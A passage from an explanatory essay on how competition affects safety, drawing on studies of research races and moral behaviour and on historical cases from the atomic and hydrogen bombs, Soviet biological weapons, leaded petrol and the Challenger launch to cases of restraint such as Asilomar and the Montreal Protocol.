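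Important proteins might also be harder to study. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that mapped a wide variety of proteins and cared less about publishing first. Quality also fell with importance in those groups, but less steeply. The difference suggests that competition lowers the quality of the most promising structures by about 0.4 standard deviations and shortens the work by more than four months. This probably understates the effect, because the public groups may have been racing a little too.

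A survey experiment gave similar results. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. Those told that a competitor was unlikely said they would finish in 17 months, while those told that one was very likely said 11. The threat of competition reduced an index of planned quality checks by only 3.4 percent, but it reduced the most substantial checks, such as repeating the main experiment, by 5 to 10 percent. In a wider survey of 8,237 researchers, people in every field expected to work faster under competition, and in nearly all fields they planned fewer checks.

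Competition can make people rush even when the prize is moderate. Hill and Stein (2023) found in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that teams that lost a race received less attention but were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. If scientists rush for a moderate advantage, firms or governments that expect the winner to take everything might rush more, though they also have more to lose from a visible failure.

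Most of the damage in this field was repairable. Other teams later produced better versions of many structures, which recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Improving a structure usually means repeating the whole experiment, and Hill and Stein estimate that these repairs have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Scientists could still redo careless work, whereas a large enough disaster would prevent a second attempt.

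### Does competition weaken moral restraint?

People who cut corners in a race often put others at risk, so it matters whether competition makes them care less about others. Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023), in *Competition and moral behavior*, invited research teams to design experiments on this question. They chose designs at random from the 95 they received and ran 45 of them with 18,123 participants. Each design compared behavior with and without competition.

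On average, competition made behaviour slightly less moral, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if competition had no effect. The effect was not statistically significant among the half of the designs that other teams had rated best.

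Huber and colleagues also estimated that the true effect varied between designs with a standard deviation of about 0.17, roughly twice the size of the average effect. If the effects follow a bell curve, competition would improve behaviour in about three designs in ten. A single experiment on competition and morality is therefore a poor guide, however large its sample. Most of the designs did not resemble a technological race, so the small average effect does not rule out a stronger one in such a race.

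*Morals and Markets* (2013), an experiment by Armin Falk and Nora Szech, had suggested a much larger effect. About 46 percent of people deciding alone were willing to let a laboratory mouse die for €10. When a buyer and a seller bargained over the mouse's life, about 72 percent of sellers would accept that price or less. Björn Bartling, Ernst Fehr and Yagiz Özdemir reproduced the difference but attributed it to repetition. The traders had made the decision many times, and people who decided repeatedly on their own also became more willing to let the mouse die.

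Markets also let people excuse themselves by saying that if they refuse, someone else will do it. Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested this in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020). They put people in groups of eight and told them that eight mice would die if even one member chose money. More people chose the money than when each decided alone about a single mouse, largely because they thought their refusal would make no difference. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment that replaced the mice with a charity.

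Those people were probably right about their own influence. If each of the other seven had a 46 percent chance of taking the money, one person's refusal would save the eight mice only about 1 percent of the time, or about a tenth of a mouse on average.

Bartling and Özdemir reported in *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2023) that people did not use the excuse when a clear social norm condemned the act, but did when there was no such norm. Andreas Ziegler, Giorgia Romagnoli and Theo Offerman compared markets where each trader could make only one harmful deal with markets where traders could make several, and so could take up deals that others refused. Moral restraint disappeared entirely in the second kind of market. A norm may therefore restrain competitors when they all accept it, but if nothing limits how much harm each can do, a few who reject it can do the harm that the others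 refuse to do.

### When competition rewards care

Firms also compete on safety. An airline that crashes loses passengers, and its insurer may charge it more. In *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney found that airlines' share prices fell after crashes that were the airline's fault, but not after other crashes. Investors evidently expected carelessness to be costly. In 1990, Nancy Rose found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents, especially among smaller carriers. Competition that lowers profits may therefore weaken safety even where customers value it.

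Passengers care about airline safety because they are on the plane, but customers reward lax standards when the harm falls on others. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett and three colleagues, studied American garages that test vehicles' exhaust emissions. Drivers wanted a certificate, and other people breathed the fumes. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed.

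Liability can make a firm pay for harm to outsiders, but only up to what it owns. Suppose a firm with assets of $2 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the firm can expect to pay at most $20 million, so it has little reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident. Insurance would help if the law required enough cover and the insurer could judge the risk, but no court could collect from the firm or its insurer after a disaster that ended civilization.

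Reputation likewise depends on customers finding out which firms are careful. Airlines have enough minor incidents for regulators and insurers to compare them. If a technology's worst failure has never happened, a careless firm can have the same clean record as a careful one and release its products sooner. Competition then rewards firms for appearing safe, or for preventing the small failures that customers notice.

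Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that if one company can bind itself to a slower, safer approach, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. UChicago Harris adds that this may explain why some companies ask for regulation of their own industry, since common rules would spare them from matching a reckless rival.

In the two-team race, when the lead is 0.2 and *e* is 0.5, a leader that irrevocably committed to complete safety would lose, because the follower could win with a safety level of almost 0.8. The chance of disaster would fall from 60 to about 20 percent, and the leader's expected payoff would still be about 0.4, the same as from winning the dangerous race. When *e* is 1, the same pledge would reduce the leader's expected payoff from 0.2 to zero, so a leader that hates losing that much would not make it.

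## Why did societies go ahead with technologies they knew were dangerous?

Models and laboratory games leave out much of what real decision-makers face, such as secrecy, uncertain science and employers with deadlines. All of these mattered in four twentieth-century cases: nuclear weapons, the Soviet biological weapons programme, leaded petrol and the last launch of the space shuttle *Challenger*. In each case somebody warned of the danger and somebody else went ahead. The cases can help explain why warnings fail, but not how often, because they leave out abandoned projects and most warnings that proved groundless. Hindsight also makes the right warning look more obvious than it did at the time.

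### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

The scientists who worked on the first atomic bombs knew beforehand that the technology could have tremendous consequences (Ord, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, 2022). Some of them briefly feared that a single explosion might destroy all life on Earth. The physicist Hans Bethe described the episode in a 1991 interview, which the journalist John Horgan published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. In 1942, Edward Teller, Bethe's colleague in a small group at Berkeley, asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy from that fusion might then make neighbouring nuclei fuse too, until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, took the problem to his superior, Arthur Compton. Meanwhile, Bethe did some calculations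 and found the idea "incredibly unlikely".

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later worked through the problem in detail. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air gains more energy from fusion than it loses. The air loses energy mainly as radiation from hot electrons, and most of this radiation escapes because air is transparent. Where the three physicists were unsure of a number, they chose the most dangerous plausible value and still found that losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin was narrowest, a factor of about 1.6, at more than 100 billion degrees. A fission bomb would have had to burn more than a thousand tonnes of fuel with perfect efficiency to heat enough air to that temperature, whereas the Hiroshima bomb burned about one kilogram.

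In 1946, a year after the first nuclear test, Trinity, the physicists wrote in their report that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions "is likely to be started", as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. They still recommended more work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. Bethe insisted that Konopinski's calculations had settled the question before the test, and that he himself worried only that the bomb might fizzle. The historian Alex Wellerstein writes on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it is hard to say how seriously people took the danger.

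Much of the uncertainty comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. According to Nautilus, Buck reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. Horgan gives the figure as slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller. Bethe said that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton and that there was "no chance whatever" of igniting the atmosphere. In a 1976 article, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later put online, Bethe wrote that nuclear reactions around a bomb would be less frequent than those inside stars, where carbon can take millions of years to burn. But soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely".

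The physicists' calculation compared energy gains with losses and did not produce a probability, so neither of Buck's possible figures could have come directly from it. The remaining risk was that the calculation was wrong. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that if an argument shows a disaster is impossible, the remaining risk is the chance that the argument is flawed multiplied by the chance of disaster if it is. If each chance were 1 in 1,000, the risk would be one in a million.

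In 1954, Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll to yield about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in the fuel. The fallout made people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat ill. The earlier calculation that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere included large margins for error, so this mistake does not show that it was close to being wrong too.

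If Compton did accept a risk of three in a million, the expected loss was about 7,000 of the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting future generations. A government might accept that risk to keep the Nazis from getting the bomb first, although Buck quoted Compton as saying that slavery under the Nazis would be better than ending humanity. But Germany had surrendered by the time of the Trinity test in July 1945, and it had never come close to building a bomb. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had left Los Alamos in late 1944, once it was clear that the Germans had given up on building one. Nearly everyone else stayed, because the war with Japan continued and the project was already well under way.

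The physicists were careful to investigate the worst possibility before testing the bomb, and they had good reason to dismiss it. But a handful of people working in secret decided how much risk everyone else should bear, and nobody outside the project could check their work.

### The hydrogen bomb

The race with Germany was over, but another began when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. That October, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb, known as the Super. The Commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

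The General Advisory Committee (1949), chaired by Oppenheimer, gave an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, a better than even chance of success within five years. A Super would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb, and only the difficulty of carrying it would limit its size. All eight members present hoped nobody would ever build one. Six advised the United States to commit unconditionally to never building one, because they thought the danger to humanity far outweighed any military advantage. They warned that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide", and argued that the United States could answer a Soviet Super as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs as with a Super of its own.

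They also doubted that the Super would be worth the cost. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) describes a calculation by Lee DuBridge, the president of Caltech and a member of the committee. The area a bomb destroys grows with the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy destroys only 100 times the area. DuBridge thought that about thirty atomic bombs would be as effective against any realistic target. Making one Super would take the material and reactor time needed for eight atomic bombs. After allowing for other costs, he estimated that the Super would destroy a given area two or three times more cheaply than atomic bombs.

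The other two members, Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light", but they made American restraint depend on what the Soviet Union did. They suggested that the president invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. The pledge would not need inspectors, because a country would have to test the bomb to know that it worked, and other countries could probably detect the test from a distance. If a country broke the pledge, the United States would still have its atomic bombs.

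The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) replied that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb and the United States not to. They thought that an American bomb might deter war, and that another country would build one even if the United States refused. They believed these reasons decisively outweighed any moral objections.

On January 31, 1950, President Harry Truman met the three officials he had asked for advice on the hydrogen bomb. The meeting lasted seven minutes, according to a 1982 article in The New York Review of Books by McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and everyone nodded. "In that case," he answered, "we have no choice." Gordon Arneson, who worked on the question at the State Department, recalled in an interview for the Truman Library that he and his three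 colleagues there had felt the same way. He thought that if the United States held back, the Russians, the British and the French would build it.

Truman's question covered only the case in which the Soviet Union would build the bomb whatever happened, and in that case most American officials thought the United States should build it too. He did not ask what the United States should do if the Soviet Union would hold back in return for American restraint. In a prisoner's dilemma, the answer would still be to build, because each side prefers having the weapon alone to neither having it. But Oppenheimer's committee preferred that nobody have it. If leaders on both sides had felt that way, each would have held back given enough assurance that the other was doing the same, and the ability to detect tests might have provided that assurance.

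Bundy thought that Truman made the right choice from the options he was given, but that his advisers should have offered him more. Nobody asked Fermi and Rabi to develop their idea, and nobody lobbied for a ban on testing, though trying for one would probably not have been very dangerous. The physicist Herbert York later compared American and Soviet tests and concluded that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet thermonuclear test in August 1953 and still had time to match the Soviet programme. Bundy found York's technical argument convincing, but thought that a president who had held back would have suffered serious political damage at home when the Soviet Union tested its bomb.

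Joseph Stalin is the main reason to doubt that a ban would have worked. Bundy found no evidence that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Soviet leaders would have seen American restraint as either a trick or a sign of weakness. He was probably right about unconditional restraint. Soviet leaders would have needed less trust to accept an agreement backed by the detection of tests, but nobody tried to negotiate one.

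Each government's preparations also gave the other a reason to hurry, and Soviet leaders thought the American effort was much larger than it was. Scientific American's *The Riddle of the Third Idea* reports that in 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs supplied such elaborate information that they took it as proof of an intensive American project and set up another team of theorists, which included Sakharov. The Super was still a low priority in the United States at the time. The Americans tested a large thermonuclear device in November 1952, and a month later Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet programme, ordered his scientists to make every effort to finish their own.

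Secrecy made it harder to find an alternative to building the hydrogen bomb. Truman forbade government employees and scientific advisers to discuss the question in public. Even George Kennan, a senior State Department official whom Secretary of State Dean Acheson had asked for advice on it, did not know how many atomic bombs the country had. In a poll taken around the time Truman announced his decision, Americans supported it by 73 to 18 percent, but Galison and Bernstein report that about half of the respondents would have preferred to seek an agreement with the Soviet Union first.

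The scientists' changes of mind suggest that circumstances mattered more than temperament. Fermi recommended work on the Super during the war, opposed it in late 1945, supported it again from 1947 and opposed it in October 1949. Oppenheimer and Harvard's president, James Conant, also changed sides. None of them wanted the destruction the weapon could cause, and its supporters mostly wanted to keep the Soviet Union from being the only country to have it.

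The decision is the clearest case here of a collective trap, at least as the leaders saw it. Nobody has used a hydrogen bomb in war, so the full harm from the decision is still unknown. If the weapons helped prevent another world war, as the Joint Chiefs hoped, the gamble may so far have succeeded. Yet people who had no say in it, including those in countries without nuclear weapons, still bear the risk.

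### The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons

Soviet officials made a similar argument about biological weapons, but this time the United States had already given up its programme, in 1969. In 1972, the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons, and became one of the three governments that kept the official copies. The treaty had no system of inspections.

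The Soviet government secretly enlarged its biological weapons programme instead of ending it. From about 1973 the programme worked partly through Biopreparat, an organization that claimed to make medicines and vaccines. By most estimates the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. The officials in charge knew they were breaking the Biological Weapons Convention, and most Soviet citizens didn't know the programme existed.

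Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that when he joined in 1975, a KGB officer told him about the treaty and said the Americans had signed it too but were lying. Alibek believed him until December 1991, when he visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation and found no sign of a programme.

American intelligence may have encouraged the false belief. Raymond Garthoff, a former diplomat, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the United States had used double agents to feed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work. The United States apparently wanted the Soviet Union to waste money. If so, the operation was itself counterproductive. It is unclear how much the reports influenced Soviet leaders, who had their own reasons for distrust and might have cheated anyway to gain an advantage.

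Scientists also had something to gain. For decades the Soviet state had suppressed genetics in favour of Trofim Lysenko's false theories. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas describe how Yury Ovchinnikov, an ambitious molecular biologist, persuaded the leadership in the early 1970s that modern biology had military uses. The weapons programme then paid for research that Soviet biologists could not easily have funded otherwise. The programme's military value was doubtful, since the country already had enough nuclear weapons to destroy any enemy.

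The people of Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg), a city of about 1.2 million, bore some of the risk without knowing it. On April 2, 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military facility there. According to a second-hand account in Alibek's book, workers had removed a clogged filter and failed to replace it. People living or working downwind fell ill over the following weeks, and most of those known to have been infected died.

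Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the KGB confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists, Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, secretly kept tissue samples and notes from 42 autopsies, which showed that many victims had inhaled the bacteria. Boris Yeltsin, who was regional party chief at the time of the accident, admitted in 1992 that the military had caused it.

The biologist Matthew Meselson and his colleagues visited the city to investigate the outbreak and published their findings in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994). They identified 77 patients, 66 of whom had died. Most of the victims had been in a narrow strip running south from the facility on April 2, when the wind was blowing in that direction. Livestock had died in villages further along the same line. The real death toll may be higher, and Alibek put it above 100. If the wind had blown towards the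 city centre, many more people would probably have died.

The government continued the programme after the accident and moved some of the work to Kazakhstan. Its denials kept other scientists from examining what had gone wrong. The country's leaders also resisted inspections in arms talks because they feared exposing Soviet weaknesses, and so gave up a way to discover that the Americans had stopped their own programme.

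The officials who believed the Americans were cheating were racing against a competitor that didn't exist, which made their policy counterproductive. But this mistake doesn't fully explain their decision, because they knew the materials were deadly and accepted the danger to their own citizens. Even if the Americans had been cheating, a city of unprotected civilians was a poor place for the work.

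### Leaded petrol

Societies adopted leaded petrol without pressure from a foreign enemy, real or imagined. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a small amount of tetraethyl lead prevented knocking, the premature burning of fuel that wastes power and damages engines. Physicians had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In early 1923 Midgley had to take a long holiday to recover from lead poisoning, and within weeks the first leaded petrol was on sale in Dayton, Ohio.

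Midgley knew that alcohol also prevented knocking. The historian William Kovarik reports in *Ethyl-Leaded Gasoline* (2005) that in 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting on a blend of alcohol and petrol. But a blend needed a lot of alcohol, whereas less than a teaspoon of the lead compound was enough for a gallon. General Motors could also patent the use of lead, while anyone could make alcohol. In 1924 the company set up the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive. The following year Midgley told fellow chemists that the lead compound was the only available material known to prevent knocking.

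The first victims of leaded petrol were factory workers. In October 1924, five men died and about 35 others fell ill at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey, some of them with violent hallucinations. At least 15 workers died in all, including earlier and later deaths at other plants. New York City, Philadelphia and several other places banned leaded petrol, and the company that sold it suspended sales in May 1925 while the US Surgeon General reviewed its safety.

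Surgeon General Hugh Cumming called a conference in Washington that month. Frank Howard, representing the company, called the additive an apparent "gift of God" that would save fuel. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead would poison people so gradually that nearly everyone would be using the fuel before the public noticed. Alice Hamilton, the country's leading expert on industrial poisons, urged the industry to find something else.

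Cumming then appointed a committee of experts, who examined 252 drivers, garage workers and other men in Ohio. In January 1926 they reported finding no case of lead poisoning caused by the fuel and no good grounds for a ban, provided that manufacturers and dealers followed safety rules. But they warned that chronic disease might take longer to appear, and recommended that the government fund further study. Sales resumed, and Congress never provided the money for the research.

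The committee could easily have missed a large harm. It had only a few months, it studied adult men, and it looked for signs of severe poisoning. If lead had lowered children's average IQ by 2.6 points, researchers would have had to test about 500 exposed and 500 unexposed children to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Once most cars ran on leaded petrol, they would have struggled to find enough unexposed children.

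For the next four decades the industry paid for most of the research. Lead and car companies funded the laboratory of Robert Kehoe, a physician at the University of Cincinnati, who argued that some lead in the body was natural and that nobody needed to act without proof of harm. Jerome Nriagu described this approach in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data" on Environmental Lead Poisoning* (1998). Kehoe's approach would have been reasonable if independent scientists had been looking for harm, but few had the money to do so. The companies could keep selling the fuel as long as nobody collected the evidence, so Kehoe did not have to falsify anything.

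Clair Patterson, a geochemist who measured lead in ancient rocks and modern seawater, changed the debate as an outsider. In 1965 he argued that Americans carried about 100 times as much lead in their bodies as they naturally would. Later research supported him. The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s, partly because lead ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution standards. Joseph Annest and colleagues reported in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980* (1983) that average blood lead fell by 37 percent in those years, closely following the fall in petrol lead.

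Algeria, the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars, stopped in July 2021, although some small aircraft still used leaded fuel. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in *Half of US Population Exposed to Adverse Lead Levels in Early Childhood* (2022) that Americans alive in 2015 had lost a total of 824 million IQ points, or 2.6 per person, to childhood lead exposure, much of it from petrol. The United Nations Environment Programme said in 2021 that the global phase-out was preventing more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. That figure is much less certain because it extrapolates from a few countries to the whole world.

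Leaded petrol was a profitable trade-off for the companies because most of the harm fell on other people. The companies' executives breathed the same air, but their share of the harm was tiny compared with their profits. They probably did not foresee how much harm low doses would do. But Henderson had described the danger accurately before most people had used the fuel, and the companies had little reason to pay anyone to find out whether he was right.

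### The *Challenger* launch

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The engineers who built the boosters knew much more about this danger than anyone knew in 1925 about low doses of lead.

They had first found heat damage to an O-ring after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. In January 1985, after the coldest launch until then, they found that gas had blown past the first ring in two of the joints. That July, Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, wrote to his managers to warn of a possible catastrophe with loss of life if the company did not make the problem a priority. Thiokol had begun work on a better joint, but the shuttle kept flying with the old one.

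On the evening before the launch, the forecast was for temperatures below freezing. On a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least as warm as on the coldest earlier flight, 53°F (12°C). Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA, asked whether they expected him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked to talk privately. In that discussion, one of them told the vice-president for engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. The company then changed its recommendation to launch, but Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation.

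The evidence about cold was stronger than the engineers managed to show. A presidential commission led by William Rogers found that all four flights at 63°F or below had O-ring damage, compared with only three of the 20 warmer ones. If temperature made no difference, the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest only about once in 300 times. But the engineers' charts did not compare damaged flights with undamaged ones, and one of the damaged flights was on a warm day. *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989) estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 percent at 31°F, but only about 2 percent at 60°F.

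Many NASA managers thought shuttle flights were much safer than the engineers did. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA lost two in 135 flights.

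The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were too few to settle this disagreement. Even if the risk of failure was 1 in 100 per flight, there was a 79 percent chance that all 24 would succeed. Managers who trusted this record were therefore like the students in Haifa who had never seen the big loss.

NASA was also in a hurry. It had flown nine missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and hoped to reach 24 a year by 1990. The commission found that this schedule strained the whole system, and that Thiokol's managers had overruled their engineers to accommodate a major customer. It also found that the officials with final authority over the launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had objected. It attributed the accident to a flawed decision and to years of poor responses to warnings. A committee of the House of Representatives reviewed the evidence later that year and blamed years of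 bad technical judgement more than poor communication.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had mostly followed the rules, not knowingly broken them and gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. When engineers first found damage to the rings, they studied it, concluded that the second ring would hold if the first failed, and classed the damage as an acceptable risk. After the next flight came back safely, slightly worse damage looked normal too. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. At each step people compared the latest flight with the one before, so they never noticed how far they had moved from the original design, which allowed no damage to the rings.

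Vaughan's theory explains well why the shuttle continued to fly after 1981. Boisjoly and his colleagues had accepted the damage for years, and they had less to gain from keeping to the schedule than the managers did. The theory also fits the loss of *Columbia* in 2003. Foam had been breaking off the fuel tank since the first flights, and NASA had come to treat this as a maintenance problem by the time a piece damaged the wing.

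Vaughan's account is less convincing for the night before the launch. The engineers no longer regarded the risk as normal and said so, and their managers overruled them. NASA usually asked contractors to prove that it was safe to fly, but this time the engineers felt they had to prove that it was not. Vaughan thought the managers were sincere, and they may have been, because people under pressure can persuade themselves that a doubtful risk is small. But waiting a day or two for warmer weather would have mattered little compared with the lives of the crew, who did not know about the argument.

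The launch was a counterproductive strategy if the managers believed the joint was safe, and a bad trade-off if they knew the risk was serious but launched to please a customer or keep to a schedule. Over the years, the evidence is stronger that they believed it was safe, though schedule pressure probably helped to produce that false belief. No rival was about to launch a shuttle, so NASA's hurry was mostly self-imposed.

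### Comparing the cases

Rivalry influenced the decisions in the nuclear and biological cases, though in one of them the decision-makers were badly wrong about their rival. In the other cases, profit and a self-imposed schedule were enough reason to go ahead. The decision-makers also differed in how much they understood. More information would have helped the Soviet leaders and NASA's managers more than Truman, whose advisers had already described the danger of the Super to him.

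None of the four histories contains good evidence that anyone in charge wanted a disaster, though a very rare motive probably wouldn't appear in so few cases. Nor are the four histories evidence that these decisions were typical, since people sometimes decide not to go ahead. The table treats the first atomic test and the hydrogen bomb separately because the reasons for going ahead were different.

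| Decision | What those in charge knew | Hoped-for gain | Who else bore the risk | Alternative | Closest description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test, 1945 | Calculations made ignition of the air extremely unlikely | A weapon to win the war | Everyone on Earth | More outside checking, or no test | Trade-off with a very small risk |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1950 | The bomb's power had no clear limit | Not falling behind the Soviet Union | People in both countries and beyond | Offer a ban on testing | Collective trap |
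| Soviet biological weapons, from 1972 | The work was deadly and illegal, but they may have thought the Americans were cheating | Military advantage, and money for biology | Nearby residents, and potentially many other countries | Obey the treaty and accept inspections | Counterproductive strategy with external costs |
| Leaded petrol, from 1923 | Lead was poisonous, but the effect of low doses was uncertain | Profit and more efficient engines | Workers, then nearly everyone, especially children | Alcohol blends | Trade-off with large external costs |
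| *Challenger*, 1986 | O-rings had failed before, and engineers feared the cold | Keeping to the schedule | The crew | Wait for warmer weather | Mainly a counterproductive strategy |

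## When have societies held back, and how typical are the disasters?

Societies have also rejected or delayed dangerous technologies that they could have built and had reasons to want. To judge how reckless people are, we have to count these cases too. For each case, it helps to know how strong the temptation was, how easily others could have detected a breach, and whether anything else would have served the same purpose.

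### Giving up germ weapons

Nearly twenty years after Truman approved the hydrogen bomb, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. In October 1969, Nixon's National Security Council staff had summarized the options in a secret paper. They wrote that a small amount of germs could infect hundreds of square miles, but the effects were hard to predict or confine. They also wrote that germs would act too slowly to be much use in retaliation, and that the United States already had nuclear weapons. Every agency except possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed keeping a full capability.

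Most officials therefore thought the country would be better off without the weapons whatever the Soviet Union did. Because this was not a collective trap, Nixon didn't need a Soviet promise before giving them up. He kept chemical weapons, however, to deter other countries from using theirs and to retaliate if they did, according to the National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*.

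The temptation may have been stronger than the secret paper implied. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, American field trials had shown that germs could kill on a massive scale, and Nixon's announcement was partly meant to persuade other countries that germ weapons were not worth having. A nuclear power has good reason to discourage a cheap weapon that almost any industrial country could make. The National Security Archive also cites two other influences on Nixon's decision: public anger during the Vietnam War and the work of Matthew Meselson, who later investigated the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Meselson gave Nixon's adviser Henry Kissinger studies of the weapons' high risk and limited usefulness.

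Outsiders could not easily detect a breach, which allowed the Soviet Union to violate the 1972 treaty for two decades. The difficulty of detection mattered little to the American decision, which did not depend on Soviet compliance.

### Scientists who stopped themselves

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a monkey virus, which causes tumours in rodents, into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and he decided to wait. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone the most worrying experiments, such as giving bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied, although no law required them to.

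The following February, about 140 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced the pause with rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Riskier work needed better-sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and the most dangerous experiments had to wait. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the work proved safer than many had feared. James Watson later regretted signing the letter.

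The scientists gave up little, because they could expect to resume most of the work within a year or two. Few laboratories had the skills, and most of those relied on public money, so anyone who published a forbidden experiment risked losing funding. Berg warned in a 2008 essay in *Nature* that such agreements come too late once companies dominate a field. The scientists' agreement also did not stop secret work, and the Soviet weapons programme adopted the new methods.

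The refusal to edit heritable human genes has lasted longer. If a scientist edits an embryo's DNA, the child may pass the change on to their own children. Françoise Baylis and colleagues reported in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries whose policies they examined prohibited starting a pregnancy with such an embryo, five of them with exceptions. None of the 96 explicitly allowed it. But in November 2018 He Jiankui, a scientist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

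The girls' father had HIV, but their parents did not need gene editing to avoid infecting them, because clinics can already wash sperm to remove the virus. Most couples who carry a genetic disease can likewise have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. These alternatives make it easier for doctors to refuse to edit embryos. The breach was hard to see in advance because it took place inside a clinic, and several foreign scientists who knew of He Jiankui's plans did not stop him.

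Many scientists could have broken the norm, and it took only one to do it, as the unilateralist's curse would lead us to expect. The harm was limited to a few children, so near-universal restraint still achieved most of its purpose. It would achieve much less against an organism that could spread. American start-ups began raising money for embryo editing in 2025, so the temptation to break the norm is also growing.

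### Saving the ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would damage the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The companies that made CFCs would have to give up an existing business, and they resisted limits for years. But in 1986 DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits. It was well placed to make the replacements, which would sell for more once CFCs were off the market. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by the end of the century, and they later decided to end it.

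Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) reports that the US government expected the Montreal Protocol to cost the country about $21 billion. The government estimated the benefits, mostly fewer deaths from skin cancer, at more than $1 trillion even if no other country acted. The United States therefore had as little reason to wait for others as it did with germ weapons. Poorer countries had more reason to stay out, but the treaty restricted trade with nonmembers, and a fund helped poorer members pay for substitutes.

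Breaches of the Montreal Protocol are unusually easy to detect because the gases it bans drift around the world. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of one of them, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. The next year Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell again.

### The warning against mirror life

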